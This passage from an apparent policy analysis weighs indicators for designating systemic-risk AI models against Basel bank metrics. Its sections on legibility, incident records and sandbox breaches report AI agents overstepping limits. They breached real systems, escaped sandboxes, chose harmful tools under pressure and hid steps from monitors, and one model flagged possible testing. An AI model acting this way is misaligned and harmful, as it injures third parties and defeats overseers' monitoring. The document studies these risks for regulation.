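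The rule can work quickly. The shopping site Shein began hosting other sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users the following February. The Commission designated it two months later. The Commission concluded that the threshold was well calibrated, based on how quickly it had designated services and how varied those services were. It did not compare the harm done by services above and below the threshold.

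ChatGPT took longer to be designated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported that ChatGPT's search function had almost quadrupled its users, from 11.2 million in late 2024 to an average of 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025. By April 2026 the figure was about 159 million, but the Commission was still assessing whether to designate the service, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large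 online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

These figures include only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat service, which doesn't have to search the web. They think the duty to assess risks could extend to the chat function as a "related system", but the question is not settled.

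Even a rule based on a single number leads to disputes over how to count. The online shop Zalando argued that only about 30 million people used the part of its site where other companies sell, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had used that part, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). A week later the same court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok based on user numbers, because the Commission had adopted its counting method in the wrong legal form, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). The Commission has since put off setting a common method,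 according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (2026). Counting each AI model's users across hundreds of hosts would lead to even more disputes.

The duties under the Digital Services Act suit harms that grow with the number of users better than many of those under the AI Act. OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and mental well-being, submit to yearly independent audits, and give outside researchers access to data. Röttger and colleagues note that some of the AI Act's duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little about bias. Designating the model behind a service as large as ChatGPT because of its reach might therefore add little. The case for designation is stronger when many services share a model. If twenty chatbots run on the same open model and each has 10 million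 users in the EU, each is far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, but any bias in the model could reach up to 200 million people.

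## Complexity in banks and in AI models

The number of users indicates how widely a fault in an AI model could spread, but not how hard the fault would be to find and fix. The complexity category in the Basel score covers a similar difficulty in banks. The Basel Committee includes it because a complex bank takes more time and money to resolve (sell, restructure or close after it fails). Until the liquidators finish, customers may be unable to reach their money, and other firms can't tell how much they have lost.

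The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) define the category's three indicators in detail.

### The three Basel indicators

*Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* are contracts that two parties agree privately, outside an exchange, and whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a customer a fixed 3% a year on €100 million and to receive a variable rate in return. If the variable rate is 2.5%, the bank pays the difference, €500,000. The €100 million itself is never paid, but the bank must report all of it as the contract's notional amount. If the bank then signs the opposite contract with another bank to cancel its risk, it reports €200 million. The indicator is therefore a poor measure of what the bank could lose, but a better guide to how much work a liquidator would have valuing and settling the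 contracts.

*Level 3 assets* are assets that a bank values using its own assumptions, because some important input can't be observed in the market. For example, a stake in an unlisted toll road that should pay €10 million a year indefinitely is worth €125 million at a discount rate of 8%, but €100 million at 10%. A liquidator would have to find a buyer and agree on a price with nothing to compare it to. The bank's assumptions also affect its score, because a more cautious valuation of the same asset adds fewer points.

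*Trading and available-for-sale securities* are bonds and shares that the bank trades or may sell, minus those that it could sell easily in a crisis. The Committee uses the remainder to indicate how much a bank might lose in a forced sale. Suppose a bank holds €100 billion of such securities. Of these, €60 billion are government bonds of the most liquid class, which it subtracts in full. Another €20 billion are good corporate bonds, which it subtracts after a 15% discount:

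indicator = 100 − 60 − (20 × 0.85) = €23 billion

Securities that the bank plans to keep until they mature are outside the indicator, even though a liquidator might have to sell them too.

### Subsidiaries, countries and Lehman Brothers

The Committee describes complexity as "business, structural and operational", but all three indicators measure financial contracts and holdings. None depends on how many companies make up the banking group or how many computer systems it runs. Banks report the number of countries where they have a branch or subsidiary, but only as an ancillary indicator, which supervisors may use to support an exceptional change to a score. A bank with €150 billion of foreign claims gets the same cross-jurisdictional points whether the borrowers are in one country or sixty.

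Cetorelli and Goldberg (2014), in *Measures of Global Bank Complexity*, proposed measures of what is missing. Organisational complexity is the number of affiliates, the legally separate companies in the group. For geographic complexity, they measured how evenly those affiliates are spread over *T* regions:

geographic complexity = *T* ÷ (*T* − 1) × (1 − Σ share²)

Each share is the fraction of a bank's affiliates in one region. The result is 0 if all of them are in the same region and 1 if they are spread evenly. With five regions, a bank that has 80% of its affiliates at home and 5% in each of the other four scores 0.44. Replacing regions with types of business gives a measure of business complexity. Both measures need only a list of affiliates, but a supervisor would still have to consider the number of affiliates, because ten spread evenly get the same score as a thousand spread evenly.

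The number of subsidiaries differs greatly between large banks. Herring and Carmassi (2010), in *The Corporate Structure of International Financial Conglomerates*, found that Citigroup had 2,435 majority-owned subsidiaries in 84 countries shortly before the financial crisis. JPMorgan Chase, which was not much smaller, had 804 in 36 countries.

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, is the standard example of a difficult resolution. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with $639 billion in assets and more than 900,000 derivative contracts. Lehman organised its business by product, with little regard to which company in the group did the work, and managed much of its cash centrally in New York. When the parent company failed, subsidiaries abroad lost access to cash and shared systems, and separate courts and administrators took over in different countries. The liquidation of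 its American brokerage alone lasted until 2022.

Lehman would rightly have scored high on the derivatives indicator, but its bankruptcy showed that the indicator ignores how hard derivatives are to unwind. A clearing house stands between the two parties to a contract and holds collateral from both. LCH.Clearnet, the clearing house for Lehman's interest-rate swaps, closed out a $9 trillion portfolio in about three weeks, and Lehman's collateral covered the losses. Disputes over contracts that Lehman had agreed directly with its counterparties went on for years. Basel's indicator adds together the notional amounts of cleared and uncleared contracts, so €1 billion of derivatives that a clearing house could close out in weeks counts the same as €1 billion that would take lawyers a decade to settle.

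Counting subsidiaries would not have been a reliable alternative. Herring and Carmassi found only 433 subsidiaries at Lehman, in 20 countries, fewer than a fifth as many as at Citigroup. A 2010 Basel Committee report on cross-border resolution counted 2,985 Lehman legal entities in some 50 countries. The two figures use different definitions of what belongs to the group, and a bank near a cut-off would have good reason to argue for the narrower definition.

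### Complexity and bank risk

Research on whether complex banks are riskier has produced mixed results. Krause, Sondershaus and Tonzer (2017) studied listed euro-area banks between 2007 and 2014 and found that complexity affected a bank's stability, but the direction of the effect depended on how complexity was measured. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021) found that American banks suffered more operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed controls, after deregulation let them expand into new kinds of business.

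*Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* (Correa and Goldberg, 2022) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Among large American banks from 1996 to 2018, those with more affiliates and a wider geographic spread tended to have less risk specific to themselves, probably because their business was more diversified, but were more exposed to risks affecting the whole system. A complex bank may thus be less likely to fail on its own but do more damage when it fails. That fits the Committee's decision to use complexity as a sign of potential harm. However, too few giant banks have gone through resolution for any of these studies to measure its cost, which is the Committee's main concern.

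### What complexity could mean for a model

Bank resolution has no exact counterpart for AI models, because a model has no creditors to repay. The closest equivalent is understanding what a model does, correcting a fault in it, or withdrawing it from use. A model that is hard to correct or withdraw can do more harm because any fault lasts longer.

A measure of complexity should provide information beyond the capability scores and user counts that regulators could already use. If two models have equal capability and equal numbers of users, the one with the higher complexity score should be harder to understand, correct or withdraw. Otherwise, the score describes only how sophisticated the model is.

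The figure should describe the model and the way it was released, not the skill of the provider's monitoring team. The Basel rules similarly require supervisors to ignore the quality of a country's procedures for winding up banks when they decide which banks to designate.

### Modalities and tools

*Modalities*, one of the criteria in Annex XIII, are easy to count, but the count mostly reflects how sophisticated a model is. Birdsong and DNA sequences each count as one modality, though only the ability to handle DNA sequences could contribute to a biological weapon. Extra modalities do make testing more laborious, because a model with four kinds of input and three kinds of output has twelve combinations to check, and a safeguard that works for text may fail for images. But this difficulty is modest, and a regulator worried about one modality would do better to ask about it directly.

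*Tool access* means a model's ability to act through other software, such as by browsing the web, running programs or sending emails. The number of tools is a poor measure of this, because a single unrestricted command line can do the work of many narrower tools. It would be better to record what the model can change, whether it can reach the internet, and which actions need a person's approval.

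Tool access indicates potential harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, states in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the potential harm from a misbehaving agent grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In a test of hacking skills, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

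However, tool access depends on the product as well as the model, which is a drawback in an indicator for designation. AISI, for example, changed the agents' access without changing the models. Removing a tool is also much easier than winding up a bank. Tool access therefore mainly indicates the harm a particular product could do, and is weak evidence of how hard the underlying model would be to correct.

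### The length of tasks a model can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

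To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The usual curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 40 hours, a working week, and *b* is 0.6. The model then succeeds at 50% of tasks that take 40 hours, 80% of those that take eight hours and 96% of those that take one hour. Anyone who wants to rely on the model will care about the difference between 50% and 80%, but a regulator may care more about the 50% figure, since an attacker can often try again.

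Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Faisal, the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a fixed horizon cut-off would go out of date even faster than a fixed compute threshold.

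The exact numbers are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of one 40-hour work week could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. With doubling every 3.6 months, that error equals about four months of progress.

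Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

A larger objection is that real work is messier than the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of models. Faisal reports that the horizons in this data, at an 80% success rate, were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating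 from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some requests may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the horizons from company data look too short, but that could hardly explain a gap this wide. Results from METR's own new tasks also support the objection. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and none of the designs was good enough.

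For designation, the time horizon is best grouped with the capability scores. Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark score accounts for most of the variation in horizons, so a regulator who has such a score learns little more from the horizon about what a model can do. The horizon does have some bearing on complexity, because an agent that works alone for longer leaves a longer record to check, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and reports that a researcher who studied the incident concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without the help of more AI. But the amount of activity depends on how long people let an agent run, which the horizon doesn't measure.

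### Cooperating agents and derived versions

Many products now divide a task among several agents. The simplest measure of complexity is the number of agents running at once, but the number of possible links between them grows faster. *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 and 100 have 4,950. In a badly designed system, one agent's error could pass along any of these links, and an investigator might find that no single agent did anything obviously wrong. Lehman's administrators had similar trouble separating companies that had shared cash and systems.

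Most arrangements are simpler than that. A hundred agents that each translate one document and report to a coordinator have only a hundred links, and a faulty agent is easy to replace. The model's provider may also not know how many copies a customer has connected. A count of agents therefore mainly measures the scale of an operation. It could help a regulator judge a particular deployment, such as a system that runs part of a power grid, but it doesn't distinguish one model from another, because nearly any recent model can run in many copies.

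*Derived versions* are models made by altering an existing one, for example by training it further on medical texts or compressing it to run on a laptop. Hugging Face lets developers state which model theirs comes from, so a regulator could count the declared derived versions of each open model. The count would miss undeclared and private versions, and it would include many near-identical copies, since several people often compress the same model in slightly different ways.

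Of these candidates, derived versions create the difficulty most like that of winding up a bank. A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a model offered only through its own service can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. But if a model has 1,000 derived versions, the maintainer of each one has to act. Even if 95% did, 50 faulty versions would remain available, along with every copy people had already downloaded.

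The number of descendants exaggerates the differences between open models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't recall them, whether the model has ten descendants or ten thousand. A yes-or-no indicator of whether the parameters are public therefore captures most of the difficulty of withdrawing a model. The number of descendants helps show how far a fault has spread, but it is close to zero on the day of release. It also rises with popularity, so a harmless but popular model would score high.

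### Legibility of reasoning

Legibility is how well someone can work out what a model is doing and why from its written reasoning. In practice, the reader is usually a monitor, often another AI model, that examines an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can raise an alarm.

Researchers have begun to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. The other two measure whether a monitor can identify how the model reached its result, and whether it can detect a property of the result, such as a hidden flaw. One score multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor catches by the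 share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of problem cases and passes 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which uses these tests, found that monitors do better when they can see a model's written reasoning than when they see only its actions. Frontier models could generally be monitored, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. These findings alone would suggest that more thorough reasoning makes a model both more capable and easier to oversee.

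Newer results are less reassuring. In May 2026, AISI drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine current oversight methods, and described in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* ways those methods could degrade as AI develops. It has since tested new models before their release, and it published the results on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models open to monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

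One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when testers ask them to. In simulated tests, monitors that saw only actions missed more forbidden behaviour by newer models than by older ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its tests of control over written reasoning don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Mills.

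Legibility passes the test that most of the other candidates fail, because when two models are equally capable and have equally many users, the less legible one is harder to understand and its faults are likely to go unnoticed for longer. But illegibility isn't harmful in itself. A small, old chatbot that writes no reasoning is completely illegible, yet it can do very little damage. An index that simply added points for illegibility would raise that chatbot's risk score, so the indicator makes sense only for models that are already capable of serious harm.

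Legibility would also be difficult to measure for designation. The result depends on which monitor the testers use, how much reasoning the model does and whether the provider shares the full text of that reasoning, which many providers withhold from customers. If legible reasoning helped a provider avoid extra duties, the provider could train its model to write reasoning that the monitor rates as legible, whether or not it matches what the model is doing. The score would then improve while oversight got worse. A regulator could reduce this incentive by using legibility only to add models to the list.

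## Which AI indicators track harm

Researchers could test the Basel score against share prices and against the bailout money that banks received in 2007–09. Neither measure is available for AI models. A model has no share price, and its provider's share price reflects expected profits, not harm to outsiders. There is also no set of past AI disasters that a regulator could rank by the harm they caused and compare with training compute or user numbers.

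That leaves three substitutes. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure a model's knowledge and skills in fields such as virology and hacking. Controlled trials measure whether people achieve more with a model's help than without it. Incident records describe what models have done outside their instructions. Tests are cheap enough to run on dozens of models, so they can produce correlations, but they are the least direct indicator of real harm. Trials are more direct, but they are slow and expensive, and better models may appear before the results do. Incidents are the most direct, but there are few of them, and most are reported by companies that searched for them.

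### Hazardous knowledge, capability and compute

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on training compute. It examined whether popular safety tests mostly measure general capability. The paper used principal component analysis to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks into one capability score per model, and estimated training compute for 21 of the models. It then calculated rank correlations of both capability and compute with the results of various safety tests.

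The paper's hazard test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Other tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and social bias. The signs below are reversed from the paper's, so a positive number means that models with more capability or compute did worse on safety.

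| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Bias in ambiguous questions | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Discrimination in decisions | −0.33 | −0.34 |

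In this sample, training compute predicted hazardous knowledge very well, at least as well as the capability score did. That supports Heim and Koessler's premise that capability predicts harm potential. But compute was a poor predictor of bias and of how easily jailbreaks would work.

The high figures probably flatter compute, because the models differed enormously in scale, from 0.5 billion parameters to 70 billion and more. A wide range makes a correlation look stronger, and a regulator mostly has to compare models near a cut-off. If those models are spread over only a fraction *u* of the full range, a correlation *r* shrinks to

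*r*′ = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With *r* = 0.91 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.48. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations. The sample also predates reasoning models. Developers now need much less compute to reach the same capability, which must weaken the correlation among models of different ages.

Even a perfect correlation with WMDP would not show that compute tracks harm, because knowing the answers to exam questions is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. Suppose an indicator correlates with a test at *a*, and the test correlates with real harm at *b*. The correlation between the indicator and harm must then lie within these limits:

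*a* × *b* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.91 and *b* is 0.5, it could be anything from 0.10 to 0.81. The 0.5 is invented, since nobody has measured *b*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that results on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Contaminated training data and training aimed at the test can make those results even less predictive.

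### What safety benchmarks add

The Joint Research Centre's study of safety benchmarks proposes using them as a second trigger alongside a capability score, and testing models in stages to save money. Every model would first take inexpensive tests. The expensive tests would be given only to models that reached a minimum level, raised concerns about manipulation or loss of control, or were intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics. The criterion for high-risk fields could catch a specialised model that general tests miss, provided that someone identifies its intended use.

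The study gives no correlations, and it describes the tests themselves as immature. It says that tests for hacking are quite well developed, but that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

Newer work supports the idea that hazard and safety tests measure several different things. *FUSE* (2026) measured twelve models' hazardous knowledge, their resistance to harmful requests, and the severity of their harmful answers. The rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between resistance and severity. With only twelve models, none of these correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the true relationships could be much stronger or absent.

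The relationship between capability and resistance also differs between studies. More knowledgeable models seemed to resist better in that sample, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological hazards. This is most likely because resistance depends on how much safety training each developer does.

A model's refusal rate can be a misleading indicator of harm. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested protein sequences generated by 32 language models, using computer checks for hazardous function. How often a model refused had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how often its output was hazardous. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced hardly any hazardous sequences. But among the other 27, models that refused more also produced more hazardous output (a correlation of 0.47),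 apparently because they were better at biology. The ability to generate valid sequences correlated with hazardous output at 0.82, and controlling for refusals made no difference. Part of that correlation probably comes from the test itself, since a sequence presumably has to be valid to be counted as hazardous.

General capability is an equally poor predictor of how a model behaves under pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task and warned them against the harmful one. It then made the safe tool fail while adding pressures such as deadlines. General capability correlated with safe behaviour at only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful choices reached 79%. OpenAI's o4-mini's rate rose from 16% to 59% when the same harmful tools were given harmless-sounding names.

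Such results are useful once a model is designated, but they are an awkward basis for designating it, because refusals depend on safeguards and the European Commission holds that safeguards do not change a model's classification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A refusal test could rate the two very differently, although anyone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards.

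GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if it had refused them all, users could have retrained their own copies to comply. A regulator deciding whether to designate a model should therefore test what the model can do with its safeguards off.

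### The hacking gap between open and closed models

A hazard test is worth running if it ranks models differently from a general capability score. Comparisons between open-weight models and the best closed models suggest that hazard tests do, but only slightly. Each figure below is the time by which open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones.

| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
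| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General benchmark scores, best open model on 3 December | 93 days |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Hacking, GLM-5.3 in October | 6–7 months |

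On these figures, a general score would make the best open models look two to four months closer to the frontier in hacking than they are. But the comparisons use different models and dates, and the low end of AISI's range equals Epoch AI's general figure. AISI also found that the hacking gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

A model that lags behind the most advanced ones is not necessarily safe. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox. A cut-off set relative to the most advanced models might exclude GLM-5.3 because it is half a year behind them, but a cut-off based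 on what a model can break into would include it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can measure whether models that score well on tests also help people in practice. The largest public one in this area of biology is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

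Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to a quarter or more than doubling it. Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take more than 300 people in each group. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised success on a typical one by an estimated factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group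 also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, but it used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A regulator who relied on the computer results would have badly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

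Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of laboratory practice, which text can't supply, only partly explained why the models hadn't helped novices. They went through the transcripts and notebooks for the task of joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials and 12 of them had succeeded, a rate of 21%. Many of the 56 had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, often after bad advice from the models. Only 29 had a chance of success, which raises the rate to 41%.

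If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic, because those who chose correctly were probably more able. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is no reassurance about current models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. No published trial of comparable size has tested a model of that generation.

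A trial could show the score on a hazard test at which a model starts to give practical help, which would give a cut-off some meaning. But the Hong trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a regulator can't wait for a trial before classifying each new model. Trials are better suited to calibrating the cheap tests every year or two.

### Incident records

Using incidents as an indicator doesn't require assuming that a test resembles reality, but incidents are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three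 cases, but missed a batch that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Rates from such records mean little without the conditions in which they were measured. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the British government test that led AISI to restrict internet access, a rate nearly 10,000 times as high. The models, their tasks and their access all differed, and the figures can't separate the effects of these differences.

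OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Before a model broke into Hugging Face in July, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities and escaped its test environment, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen.

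Almost any measure of scale or general capability would have flagged the models in these records. They come from two frontier companies whose models lead the capability rankings, and they were very likely trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Hazard tests for hacking would have flagged them for a more relevant reason. User numbers would have missed any model still in testing, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behind Anthropic's fourth case. Tool access would have identified the dangerous setups, since all four of Anthropic's cases required an internet connection.

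This only weakly supports the compute threshold, because the threshold also covers models with no known incidents. The record can't show whether the threshold misses harmful models either, because smaller developers with no reported incidents may have had none or may never have searched their transcripts. The AI Act could entrench this gap, since its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of systemic-risk models, and models that the rule misses will seldom appear in the reports. The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about escapes from containment. If it sent the same questions to a sample of developers below the threshold, it could compare their answers with those from developers above it.

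### Fewer sandbox breaches from a more capable model

Recorded incidents and unsafe behaviour in tests can also fall as capability rises. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

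Capability rose over the same period. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 in hacking tests. METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also became better at finding vulnerabilities. A capability score would rank Mythos 5.2 as more dangerous than Mythos 5, even though the breach rate fell to less than a twelfth of what it had been. Training compute would not reveal that fall either, because fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour while adding very little to the total compute.

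The improvement may be smaller in practice than in the test. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The breach rate doesn't belong in a designation rule, because it measures how likely a model is to misbehave rather than how much harm it could do. Mythos 5.2 could do at least as much harm as Mythos 5 if someone misused it, or in the few cases where it broke out. The breach rate is more useful for deciding how strict a designated model's safeguards must be. Anthropic used incidents this way in 2026, when it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

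### The Annex XIII criteria on the four tests

The table below rates each criterion in Annex XIII on the four tests for an indicator. Benchmarks and evaluations are split into two rows because general benchmarks and hazard tests have different strengths. The criteria known early are at best fair guides to harm, and the better guides are not available until late.

| Criterion | Tracks harm potential | Known early | Outsiders can check it | Adds information |
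|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Poor: Falcon 180B performs worse than Llama 3 8B | Good: the developer sets the number before training | Fair: anyone can count them, but only in open models | Poor: compute and data already imply the number, though it also indicates running costs |
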